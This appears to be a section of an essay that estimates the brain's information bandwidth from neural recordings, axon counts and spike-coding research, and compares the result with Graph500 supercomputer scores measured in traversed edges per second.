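Much of the evidence from living animals comes from H1, a cell in the fly's visual system. H1 fires faster when the scene moves horizontally inward and slower when it moves outward, and experimenters can record from it for many hours. It lies four layers behind the light receptors and receives thousands of synapses, as do cells in a monkey's primary visual cortex.

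Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, held a fly still in front of a screen showing vertical stripes that moved from side to side at random. They cut the recording from H1 into 3-millisecond bins, marked each bin as containing a spike or not, and treated short runs of bins as words, so a 30-millisecond window, for example, gives a ten-letter word. The frequencies of the words gave a total entropy of 157 bits per second. The team then repeated the same movements many times and collected the different words that H1 produced at each moment. The variety of these words is the noise entropy, about 79 bits per second. Subtracting it from the total leaves 78 bits of information per second, or 1.8 bits per spike.

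Researchers call this the direct method because it requires no theory of what the neuron encodes. The figures imply a rate of about 43 spikes per second. At that rate, with 3-millisecond bins, the entropy can be at most 4.3 bits per spike. H1's spike trains had an entropy of 3.6, so they were nearly as varied as possible, and about half of that variety was noise.

Strong and colleagues repeated the analysis with bins of 2 to 800 milliseconds. As the bins got shorter, the entropy grew about forty-fold and the information grew almost in proportion. If the fine timing had been pure noise, shorter bins would have raised the entropy but not the information.

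Entropy estimates come out too low when data are scarce, because some of the words a neuron can produce have not yet been observed. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of zero when the true value is one bit. The error is much larger for long words. At 40 spikes per second, a window of 100 milliseconds has about 200,000 reasonably likely words, and Strong and colleagues calculated that observing each of them once would take more than three hours. Noise entropy is underestimated more than total entropy, because each moment of the stimulus yields only one word per repetition, and this makes the information estimate too high.

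The team therefore calculated the entropy from different fractions of the data and extrapolated the trend to an infinitely long recording. As a check, they counted how often two randomly chosen words were identical, which gives a lower limit on the entropy and needs far less data. In *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues compare such methods to the birthday problem. Among 23 people, there is a reasonable chance that two share a birthday, so someone could estimate the number of days in a year from coincidences in a small crowd, without meeting a person for every date.

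For H1, the two estimates stayed within 10 to 15% of each other until the windows approached 100 milliseconds, where there was too little data for a reliable comparison. Sampling bias therefore probably accounts for little of the 1.8 bits per spike.

How much information a spike carries depends on the stimulus. According to *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997), the fly neuron H1 fires irregularly when the scene moves at constant speed, and the variance of its spike count roughly equals the mean, as in many cortical recordings. When the motion varies over time, the spikes become much more reproducible. They then carry more than twice the information they would if their counts were as variable as under constant motion. Experiments with unchanging stimuli can therefore make a neuron look noisier than it is in normal use.

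Nemenman and colleagues took the fly outdoors, to where they had caught others of its kind. They rotated it along paths modelled on the flights of real flies, at half the natural speed, and recorded H1's response to 100 repetitions of a five-second stretch. The measured information doubled as they narrowed the time bins from 25 to 0.2 milliseconds, and it rose by nearly a third between 2 and 0.2 milliseconds alone. The motion contained almost nothing faster than 30 cycles per second, so the neuron was not simply following rapid changes in the scene.

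The extra information was about the fly's motion. The team found that among pairs of spikes that looked the same at 2-millisecond resolution, slightly different gaps within the pair corresponded to different patterns of motion, and a shift of the whole pair corresponded to a shift in when the motion changed direction. For a bandwidth estimate, though, the gain is modest. Tenfold finer timing raises the theoretical limit by 3.3 bits per spike, and H1 delivered almost one extra bit per 25 milliseconds, in which it would fire about once at the rate seen in the laboratory.

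*Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports that a single H1 spike provides 1.53 bits about the motion. If each spike carried its information independently, 37 spikes per second would provide 56 bits per second, but the whole train carried more. Some of the information therefore lies in patterns of several spikes, and a figure in bits per spike is an average over the train.

### Other animals and the cortex

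Other measurements use an older technique that William Bialek and colleagues introduced in 1991. The experimenter reconstructs the stimulus from the spikes as well as possible, usually with a simple linear filter, and calculates how much information the reconstruction gives about the stimulus. The neuron must have sent at least that much. Stevens and Zador applied this method to their noiseless model, where they knew the true information rate, and found that the estimate was accurate at low firing rates but far too low at high ones.

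The table compares results from several animals. The firing rates are those implied by the other two figures.

| Neuron | Stimulus | Method | Bits per second | Bits per spike | Spikes per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly, H1 | Moving stripes | Direct | 78 | 1.8 | 43 |
| Frog, auditory nerve | Artificial noise | Reconstruction | 46 | 1.4 | 33 |
| Frog, auditory nerve | Frog calls | Reconstruction | 133 | 7.8 | 17 |
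| Cricket, sensory neuron | Mechanical motion | Reconstruction | 294 | 3.2 | 92 |
| Salamander, retina | Random spots | Reconstruction | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Macaque, visual area MT | Varying motion | Reconstruction | 5.5 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Macaque, visual area MT | Varying motion | Direct | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |

The frog results, which Fred Rieke, Deana Bodnar and Bialek published in 1995, show how much the stimulus matters. When the sounds had the statistics of frog calls instead of artificial noise, the same kind of neuron fired half as often and conveyed five times as much information per spike. About 90% of the spike train's entropy carried information about the sound, compared with about 20% for artificial noise. Measurements made with an artificial stimulus can therefore give a figure for bits per spike that is several times too low.

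The macaque figures are the most relevant to the human brain. In *Efficient Discrimination of Temporal Patterns by Motion-Sensitive Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex* (1998), Buračas, Zador and colleagues recorded from alert monkeys in area MT, a part of the cortex that responds to visual motion. The direct method gave 2.5 times as many bits per spike as reconstruction. Strong and colleagues also analysed three minutes of another team's recordings from motion-sensitive cells in monkey cortex and got about 2 bits per spike, using 5-millisecond bins. Both direct estimates are close to H1's, although the neurons in Buračas's recordings fired much less often than H1 and so had a higher limit per spike.

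A spike that arrives late in a response can add little information. In *Time Course of Information about Motion Direction in Visual Area MT*, monkeys watched dots move in one direction for about a quarter of a second. The number of spikes a neuron fired in the first 100 milliseconds gave 80% of the information about direction that its total count gave. A neuron that happened to fire too much early in the response tended to keep doing so, so averaging over a longer time could not remove the error.

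Some cortical neurons are very reliable. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that had learned to explore objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within few-millisecond periods after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. That minimum is above zero for most neurons, since a neuron that averages half a spike per touch must fire on some touches and not others.

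### Jitter, failed transmission and noise

A bits-per-spike figure measured near the cell body can overstate how much information reaches the synapses. The voltage across an axon's membrane depends on ion channels that open and close partly at random. In a thin axon, so few channels are involved that their randomness changes how fast a spike travels. Recording inside such axons is very difficult, so Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated the axons channel by channel.

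In an unmyelinated axon 0.2 micrometres thick, the typical width of parallel fibres in the cerebellum, spike times varied by 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes began and by about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres. The direct method gave 3.5 bits per spike at the start and 2.6 after 2 millimetres. By the logarithmic formula, the wider jitter accounts for about 0.7 bits of the 0.9-bit loss. The axon also produced occasional spurious spikes, and some spikes fell into early and late groups depending on what had preceded them. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive.

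The simulated axon had the ion channels of a squid, and at this thickness it produced about one spurious spike per second. That is six times Lennie's average firing rate for the human cortex, so a cortical axon this noisy would carry more false spikes than true ones. Channels from rodent cortex produced the same kinds of error, but the exact figure of a quarter of the information lost should not be applied to the human brain. Local cortical axons are also somewhat thicker, about 0.3 micrometres on average. Faisal and Laughlin found that axons above 0.5 micrometres are reliable, and they cite measured jitter of about 0.01 milliseconds in myelinated axons several micrometres thick. Jitter therefore affects the short, thin connections much more than the thick fibres between distant regions.

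Failed transmitter release at synapses probably causes a bigger loss of information. In *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, Zador (1998) notes that cortical neurons can time spikes to within a few milliseconds or better, but the synapses that drive them often fail to release transmitter and vary in how much they release. He suggests that synapses are the main bottleneck for information passing through cortical circuits.

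By this bound, a neuron that fires once per second with one-millisecond precision can send at most 11.4 bits per spike. If a synapse passes on half of the spikes at random, the receiving neuron can get at most 5.2 bits per spike sent. If it passes on only one in ten, the limit falls to 1.0 bits. But if the axon makes five synapses onto the same neuron, each with a one-in-two chance of release, and the neuron can detect a single release, the limit rises to 10.9 bits. *Detecting and Estimating Signals over Noisy and Unreliable Synapses* (2000) likewise finds that single cortical synapses cannot transmit reliably and that a few in parallel do much better.

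Synaptic failures reduce the information any one receiver gets, but they hardly affect the source count. Each synapse fails independently, so a spike that fails at half of 5,000 synapses still reaches the other 2,500. Failures may also save resources. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) shows with model synapses that the information carried by each released packet of transmitter can rise as failures become more common.

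Unreliable synapses also blur the timing of the spikes that the receiving neuron fires. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision*, which simulates a neuron in the hippocampus, attributes an average timing error of 2.5 milliseconds to random neurotransmitter release and at most 0.15 milliseconds to ion channels. With all noise sources included, the error was about 3 milliseconds. Increasing the timing error from 1 to 3 milliseconds lowers the limit on information per spike by 1.6 bits.

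The network itself also adds noise. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the whisker area of rat cortex and estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among its target neurons. These are spread over thousands of targets, so any particular target is unlikely to fire one. But the disturbance grows as it spreads, so one accidental spike is enough to change the detailed firing pattern of the surrounding network.

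From this amplification, London and colleagues calculated that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that precise spike timing can survive only if many inputs arrive together and push the voltage up sharply, and they rarely saw such events. Hires and colleagues studied the same part of the cortex, in mice, and found very reliable spikes just after touch. The two results seem to conflict but may describe different conditions, since touching an object could produce the sudden, shared input that London and colleagues say is needed.

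### Rate codes and timing codes

These findings bear on a long dispute about which features of a spike train matter to the brain. Supporters of a rate code hold that a neuron's message is its average firing rate over some period and that the exact spike times are mostly noise, while supporters of a timing code hold that the times carry part of the message. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes the question as still open, although researchers commonly assume a rate code in which the noise averages out over many neurons.

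Michael Shadlen and William Newsome made an influential case for rate codes with a model in which a neuron's voltage wanders randomly up to its threshold, so that any temporal pattern in the inputs disappears. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* objects that the model predicts small, steady fluctuations in voltage, whereas neurons recorded in living animals have quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps, as though many inputs had fired together. London and colleagues found such events to be rare, so the dispute depends partly on how often they occur in the cortex at large.

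Rate coding and timing coding are more similar than their names suggest. If a firing rate can rise and fall within a few milliseconds, measuring it requires precise timing. Buračas and colleagues found that the responses of MT neurons fitted a random process whose rate changed over time with very high precision. A receiver that ignored the timing of these spikes would lose information, even if one calls this a rate code.

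To estimate bandwidth, we need to know only the time resolution at which receivers read spikes, whatever the code is called. If they count spikes in 100-millisecond windows, a neuron firing 50 times per second produces an average of five spikes per window. Even without noise, the count can convey at most 0.8 bits per spike, compared with 5.7 bits for timing to the millisecond. At one spike per second, most windows are empty, so the count essentially records which window a spike fell in. The limit is then 4.8 bits per spike, compared with 11.4 for millisecond timing. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the two limits are 7.4 and 14.1 bits. Millisecond timing therefore raises the limit about sevenfold for neurons firing 50 times per second, but only about twofold for the sparse firing that the brain's energy supply implies.

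Under a rate code, noise reduces the information per spike below these limits. If the variance of a neuron's spike count is as large as its mean, a receiver that needs a reliable value quickly has to average over many neurons carrying the same signal. Their messages are largely redundant, so the group carries much less information per spike than the limit for one neuron. A timing code needs less of this redundancy, but its inputs must be coordinated well enough to overcome the network's noise.

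### Information for the experimenter and for other neurons

All the figures from living animals measure information about a stimulus that an experimenter chose. A neuron in the cortex may also respond to attention, to the animal's own movements or to its internal state, and these differ from one repetition to the next. The direct method counts all such responses as noise, even if other neurons depend on them. H1 carried 1.8 bits per spike about the moving stripes, while the total entropy was 3.6 bits per spike. If some of the remaining entropy was a signal about something else, the neuron was sending more than 1.8 bits per spike, up to a limit of 3.6 at that resolution.

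The analysis can also overestimate how much information neurons use, because it measures what someone could learn from a perfect record of the spikes they receive. Nemenman and colleagues showed that shifts of a fraction of a millisecond in H1's spikes correspond to different movements of the scene. Testing whether the fly's flight muscles respond to that difference would take a separate experiment.

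The results also depend on which neurons were recorded. Those in the table fired between 2 and 92 times per second, and the average human cortical neuron probably fires far less often. Slower neurons have a higher limit per spike, but it is hard to measure how much of it they use. At 0.16 spikes per second, 100 repetitions of a five-second stimulus would yield about 80 spikes, far too few to estimate noise entropy word by word. The theoretical limit for such a neuron is about 14 bits per spike at one-millisecond precision. The 1.5 to 2 bits per spike measured in monkey cortex came from neurons that fire faster, so applying that figure to this neuron is an extrapolation.

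## Adding up the brain's traffic in bits per second

Estimating the whole brain's traffic requires knowing the number of axons, how often they fire, and how much information each spike carries. In his conversations with Carlsmith, Christiano used these to estimate about 10^11 bytes per second of traffic over short distances and 10^9 over long distances. Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversations give his inputs and totals but not the steps between them, most of which are easy to reconstruct.

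### Christiano's arithmetic

If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires once per second and sends 10 bits with each spike, together they send 10^12 bits, or 1.25 × 10^11 bytes, per second. This total counts each spike once, at the neuron that sends it, however many synapses it reaches.

Christiano started his long-distance estimate from the corpus callosum, which he took to contain about 10^8 axons. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second, an eighth of his total of 10^9. He remarked that callosal axons account for a significant fraction of the length of all axons, so the rest presumably comes from long axons elsewhere. At the same rate, the full total requires about 800 million long axons.

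Most of the short-distance traffic in this calculation comes from the cerebellum, because most of the brain's neurons are there. The 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex contribute only 2 × 10^10 bytes per second, so a comparison that concerns only the cortex should use a figure about six times smaller than Christiano's.

### How many axons travel far

Christiano's figure for the corpus callosum is probably too low. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, multiplied a published density of 370,000 axons per square millimetre by the callosum's cross-section, which averaged 689 square millimetres in 1,065 volunteers, to get 260 million axons. A later, lower measurement of the density would give about 195 million. Similarly, *Mapping Human Corpus Callosum Connectivity With Diffusion Spectrum Imaging* cites more than 200 million, and *Single-shot T1 mapping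 of the corpus callosum* cites more than 300 million.

Axons that stay within one hemisphere are harder to count, because they join and leave the large bundles at many points. MRI scans can trace the bundles from the movement of water along them, but they show only the relative strength of connections. Rosen and Halgren converted strength into axon counts using the corpus callosum, where each line traced by the scan corresponded to about two axons. They applied the same ratio to 360 areas of cortex and estimated that 2.4 billion axons run between areas, 51% of which connect adjacent areas. About 1.2 billion therefore reach beyond a neighbouring area, roughly one for every ten of the cortex's 11.5 billion pyramidal cells.

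The volume of the white matter provides a check on this result. Rosen and Halgren calculate that 2.4 billion axons already fill 96% of it, so many more would fit only if they were thinner. Some axons are thinner. In the samples described in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, the median short fibre had about 40% less cross-section than the median callosal fibre. But even doubling the number of axons shorter than 40 millimetres would raise the total by only 37.5%.

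When Rosen and Halgren repeated the analysis with another team's tracing of the same kind of scans, they got 840 million axons between areas. This analysis probably undercounts axons, because it put only 110 million in the callosum, less than half the number implied by the callosum's axon density and cross-section. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, caution that a ratio measured in the orderly callosum may not hold in more tangled tracts.

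Hilgetag and Zikopoulos estimate that about 80% of cortical neurons, or roughly 13 billion, have an axon in the white matter. Most of these axons are short. Many are U-fibres, which loop under a fold of the cortex to a neighbouring area. *Mapping Short Association Fibers in the Early Cortical Visual Processing Stream* gives their length as 3 to 30 millimetres and their share of all white-matter fibres as almost 90%.

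Estimates of the long fibres' share vary. *Surface-based tracking for short association fibre tractography* estimates that the long bundles contain about 10% of the connections between cortical areas. In *The Nomenclature of Human White Matter Association Pathways*, Mandonnet, Sarubbo and Petit (2018) report an older estimate of about 2% for long fibres within a hemisphere and another 2% for the callosum, but warn that it depends on unconfirmed assumptions. If each pyramidal cell sends out one fibre, these shares imply between 460 million and 1.2 billion long axons. Christiano's total requires 800 million, which is within this range, so it remains plausible even though his count for the callosum is low.

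It is uncertain how common U-fibres are in primates. Capen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Connectional neuroanatomy of U-fibers in the rhesus monkey brain*, point out that no one had systematically used tracers to test this. U-fibres also fit neither of Christiano's two distances well. Ten billion short white-matter fibres at 10 bits per second each would carry 1.25 × 10^10 bytes per second over distances of up to about three centimetres. Counting them as long-distance links would raise his long-distance total more than tenfold.

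Any one long route has only a small share of the total capacity. Rosen and Halgren estimate that a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 axons. At Christiano's rate, these axons together carry 62,000 bits per second, about as much as a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

### A range for each distance

The table combines these axon counts with a range of firing rates and of bits per spike. The low case uses 2 bits per spike, the value measured in monkey cortex, and the high case uses 10, close to the theoretical limit for a neuron firing twice per second with millisecond timing. The middle case uses 5, roughly the geometric mean of 2 and the limit at its firing rate, which is about 12.

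| | Low | Middle | High | Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes per second per neuron | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per spike | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 10^11 | 10^11 | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| **Short-distance total (bytes per second)** | 2.5 × 10^9 | 3.1 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Long axons | 4.6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^8 (implied) |
| **Long-distance total (bytes per second)** | 1.2 × 10^7 | 3.8 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^9 | 10^9 |

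The high case for long-distance traffic includes axons between touching areas, some of which are only a few millimetres long. Firing rates contribute the most to the spread between the low and high cases, varying by a factor of 20, whereas bits per spike and the number of long axons each vary by a factor of about 5.

Christiano's totals fall between the middle and high cases, but Lennie's energy budget suggests that Christiano's long-distance figure is too high. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, a cortical neuron can send at most about 14 bits per spike with millisecond timing. That limits the total for 1.2 billion long axons to 3.4 × 10^8 bytes per second, a third of Christiano's figure and slightly below the middle case. Neurons with long axons may fire more often than the average cortical neuron, which would raise the limit.

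### The optic nerve as a check

The optic nerve is a good place to test such sums because its fibres are easy to count and experimenters control the signal that enters the eye. In humans, about a million axons leave each eye, all from retinal ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply this number by 50 spikes per second, a rate that only very strong stimuli produce, and by 2 bits per spike. This gives at most 100 million bits per second.

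Recordings from animals point to a lower figure. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports that in guinea pig retinas, 19 cells with brisk responses sent an average of 21 bits per second each, and 23 cells with sluggish responses sent 13. If human cells send as much, and each sends something different, a million of them would send 13 to 21 million bits per second. Carlsmith mentions a similar estimate of 20 million, based on a 2004 study by Koch and colleagues.

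*Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that ganglion cells in awake mice fire 34 times per second on average but typically send only 7.5 bits per second, or 0.3 bits per spike. Cells in retinas removed from the eye send almost as much information per second with far fewer spikes, at 2.3 bits per spike. A million cells like those in the awake mice would send 7.5 million bits per second.

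Christiano's estimate of 10 bits per second per axon gives 10 million bits per second for the optic nerve, which is within the range of these measurements. The agreement is a coincidence, because he assumed too few spikes per second (1 instead of 34) and too many bits per spike (10 instead of 0.3), and the two errors cancel. At 34 spikes per second and millisecond precision, a cell could in theory send up to 214 bits per second, nearly 30 times what the mouse cells sent. Christiano's errors would not cancel in the cortex, where neurons fire about once per second or less.

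The measured rates also depend on what the eye sees. Rabbit cells shown simple flashing spots sent only 2 to 3 bits per second. In *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) found that brighter surroundings make ganglion cells fire more and send more information. These rates therefore apply to particular conditions, and the nerve's capacity may be higher.

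### Overlap between neurons

Adding up axons gives the right amount of information only if every axon carries a different message. Neurons A and B together send

information(A) + information(B) − overlap,

where the overlap is whatever a receiver could learn from either one alone. If two neurons send 10 bits each and 4 of those bits are the same, the pair sends 16 bits, and a simple sum gives 20. Neighbouring neurons receive many of the same inputs, so some overlap is almost certain.

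Zheng and Meister argue that the brain has little redundancy. Many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in only two copies, one on each side. In the primate retina, just one cell of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field, which suggests that the brain has no spare copy of the damaged area.

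This is good evidence against exact duplicates, but signals can overlap without being identical. The retina has about 100 types of neuron, and ganglion cells of different types that cover the same point all respond to the same patch of light. As evidence that neurons are precise, Zheng and Meister also mention that a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole animal can. But if the monkey makes good use of its other neurons, those neurons must add little information about that choice, so the signals must overlap a lot.

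In recordings from the prefrontal and motor cortex, two or three variables often describe most of the activity of large groups of neurons. If this holds generally, adding up the bits carried by each axon would give far too high a total. Zheng and Meister suspect that the simplicity comes from the experiments, since an animal that makes the same choice between two options all day gives its neurons little to represent. Testing this would require recordings from many neurons during more varied behaviour.

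Overlap matters less to an engineer who wants to reproduce every spike, because the redundant spikes still have to be transmitted. A machine that only has to do the same job as the brain could send each shared message once.

Counting a spike again at every synapse it reaches would inflate the total much more, although the copies add no information. With that method and 5,000 synapses per neuron, Christiano's short-distance total would have been 6 × 10^14 bytes per second.

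### Dendrites, chemicals and glia

The largest omission is probably traffic within neurons. Christiano said that the brain has more communication over very short distances than his short-distance total includes, but gave no number. Dendrites carry continuously varying voltages as well as spikes, and such voltages can carry a lot of information. For example, the eye's cone cells respond to light with a varying voltage. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cone can distinguish about 100 voltage levels and change its signal about 20 times per second, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits per second, 27 times Christiano's figure for an axon. Although cones are not dendrites, the comparison suggests that a total for dendrites could be much larger than one for axons.

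Diffusing chemicals probably add little to the brain's total traffic. Carlsmith notes that neuropeptides, larger molecules that some neurons release, can drift for minutes and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away. They often act on whole groups of neurons, so thousands of cells receive the same message. Their effects also start slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes. Signals this slow and widely shared can be very important to the brain while carrying few bits per second.

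Glia are harder to assess. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, and by one estimate each human astrocyte, a star-shaped type of glial cell, influences about two million synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes track evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons in about 120 milliseconds, but many of their signals take seconds. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Christiano made the related argument that the brain spends a large share of its energy and volume on axons, which would be strange if it had a better way to communicate. This indirect evidence is consistent with the slow speed of most glial signals.

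Direct electrical connections between neurons are fast, so the same argument does not apply to them. One expert told Carlsmith that a model could update such a connection at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 1,000 updates per second, compared with about one for an ordinary synapse. The two kinds of connection would then produce equal numbers of updates if electrical connections were about 1,000 times rarer. Electrical connections are much rarer than ordinary synapses, but Carlsmith gives no count.

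### Ten bits per second of behaviour

Zheng and Meister also estimated that a person's behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, and English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that this is like choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

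People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. It has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits, so the player took in about 12 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits works out at 5 bits per second, and the record for a deck of cards at 18. Some published estimates are higher, including 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is a round number for a range of roughly 5 to 50.

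Christiano's long-distance total is 8 × 10^9 bits per second, 800 million times the behavioural figure of 10 bits per second. The two differ mainly because the behavioural figure includes only a person's final choices. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it includes which key a person presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. The brain has to move far more data to arrive at each choice. AlexNet, an artificial network for recognising images, takes in 1.2 million bits per image and selects one of 1,000 categories, which is 10 bits. It could not work if its internal links carried only 10 bits per image. The behavioural figure is therefore not an upper limit on the brain's internal bandwidth.

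Zheng and Meister do not think this fully explains the gap. They can see why vision needs many neurons working in parallel, but not why areas far from the senses and muscles need billions of neurons to handle one task at a time. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple decisions. One possibility they suggest is that many of the neurons might be needed to reroute data within the brain. People switch between small tasks several times per second, and each switch requires new routes for data from the senses and to the muscles. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so a deep mystery.

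Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts the figure for conscious tasks but objects that it leaves out unconscious ones such as walking. Including them could give a much higher rate. Zheng and Meister reply to an objection about unconscious processing, but they address what the brain learns from the images it sees, not how much information it takes to keep a walking body upright. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorbed only about 2 bits about the angles of lines in their surroundings.

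Their comparison with flies has a similar weakness. They calculate that a tethered fly's turning force conveys 0.62 bits per second about the motion it sees, about a hundredth of what its H1 neuron conveys. As they acknowledge, turning is only one part of controlling flight. Sauerbrei's objection could change the figure for human behaviour considerably without closing the gap. If counting posture and walking raised it a thousandfold, to 10,000 bits per second, it would still be about 300,000 times smaller than the middle estimate of the brain's long-distance traffic.

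## Benchmark comparison: traversed edges per second

Bits per second are an awkward unit for large computers, whose internal links differ in speed by factors of ten or more. AI Impacts instead used a benchmark that measures how fast a whole machine moves data, expressed as a single number in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The group counted the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and treated the total as the brain's TEPS score.

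### The Graph500 benchmark

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined in pairs by edges. A social network is a graph of people and friendships, and a brain is roughly a graph of neurons and synapses. Graph500, which began in 2010, ranks computers by how fast they search a very large graph. According to SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, Graph500's designers first developed it to help the US Department of Defense buy computers for data-heavy tasks that the existing arithmetic benchmarks did not cover.

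*Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Entrants choose a scale, S, and a program generates a random graph with 2^S vertices and 16 times as many edges, so the average vertex has 32 connections. The program places each edge in one cell of a square table that has a row and a column for every vertex. To choose the cell, it divides the table into quarters, picks one with probabilities of 57%, 19%, 19% and 5%, and repeats the process within that quarter until it reaches a single cell. As a result, a few vertices have a great many edges and most have few. The program then shuffles the vertex numbers, so that vertices joined by an edge are usually far apart in memory.

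The timed task is a breadth-first search, which starts at one vertex, finds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. For example, a graph might have six vertices, A to F, and seven edges: AB, AC, BC, BD, CE, DE and EF. A search from A finds B and C in the first round. In the second round, it finds D from B and E from C. In the third, it finds F from E. The result is a table that records, for each vertex, the vertex from which the search reached it.

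A plain search follows every edge from both ends, so it makes 14 checks in this example, and only five of them find a new vertex. *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (2017) explains that most checks fail because the vertex at the other end has already been found. A faster method reverses direction partway through the search. It checks the neighbours of each unfound vertex for one that it has just found, and stops at the first match. After the first round of the example, D's first check finds B, E's first check finds C, and F's only check, of E, fails. That makes three checks, compared with six for the plain method in the same round. Kogge writes in *Graph Exploration and Breadth First Search* that most modern programs switch between the two directions.

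The score is the number of edges in the part of the graph the search covers, divided by the search time. If searching the small graph took a microsecond, the score would be 7 million TEPS with either method. The program runs 64 searches from random starting points, one at a time, and averages the scores. The score excludes the time spent building the graph in memory and checking the results.

Following an edge involves almost no arithmetic. The processor reads the number of a neighbour, checks whether the search has already found it, and sometimes records a result. The check can require data from any address in memory, and the address is unknown until the processor reads the edge, so the processor can seldom fetch the data in advance. In a machine with thousands of processors, the data is usually in another processor's memory, so the check also requires a network message. Green (2021) writes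 in *ButterFly BFS* that searches can slow down by up to a factor of ten when they move from one computer to several, partly because of the network's bandwidth and latency.

The best machines for graph traversal are not necessarily the best at arithmetic. Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025) reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was first on Graph500 in June 2025 but seventh on the TOP500, which ranks machines by floating-point speed.

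### The brain's score

AI Impacts multiplied its range for the number of synapses by its range for the average firing rate:

- low: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS
- high: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

This estimate counts delivered signals, with each synaptic event as one traversed edge. Most of the spread between the low and high figures comes from the firing rate, which differs by a factor of 20, while the number of synapses differs by a factor of only 1.8. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, the brain performs 2.9 × 10^13 to 5.1 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the range. With the textbook range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the full range widens to between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 TEPS.

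A brain cannot run the benchmark. AI Impacts notes that a computer can represent many different graphs, whereas nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly. It suggests treating the brain's score as a lower limit on the communication a computer needs to simulate a brain down to its connections and spikes. Such a simulation has to follow at least that many edges per second to run as fast as the brain.

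### Records since 2014

When AI Impacts published its estimate, Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record at 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS. This was just above the low estimate for the brain and about 1/27 of the high one. AI Impacts concluded that, if communication is the main bottleneck, existing hardware could probably perform at the level of a brain, or at least at 1/30 of that level.

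The table shows how the record has risen. The search times follow from the number of edges and the score.

| List | Machine | TEPS | Edges in the graph | Time for one search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 2.4 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 1.5 seconds |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 7.1 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 0.25 seconds |
| June 2024 | Fugaku | 1.66 × 10^14 | 7.0 × 10^13 | 0.42 seconds |
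| November 2024 | Fugaku | 2.04 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 0.69 seconds |
| November 2025 | 8,192 H100s | 4.1 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 0.09 seconds |

The June 2020 score comes from Graph 500 (2020). Fujitsu (2024) announced Fugaku's last record, which still led Graph 500's list in June 2025. NVIDIA set the November 2025 record on a cluster of H100 graphics processors (GPUs) in a CoreWeave data centre in Dallas. The cluster searched a graph the same size as Sequoia's about 17 times as fast. Its score is about two thirds of the high estimate for the brain and eight to fourteen times the estimate based on Lennie's firing rate.

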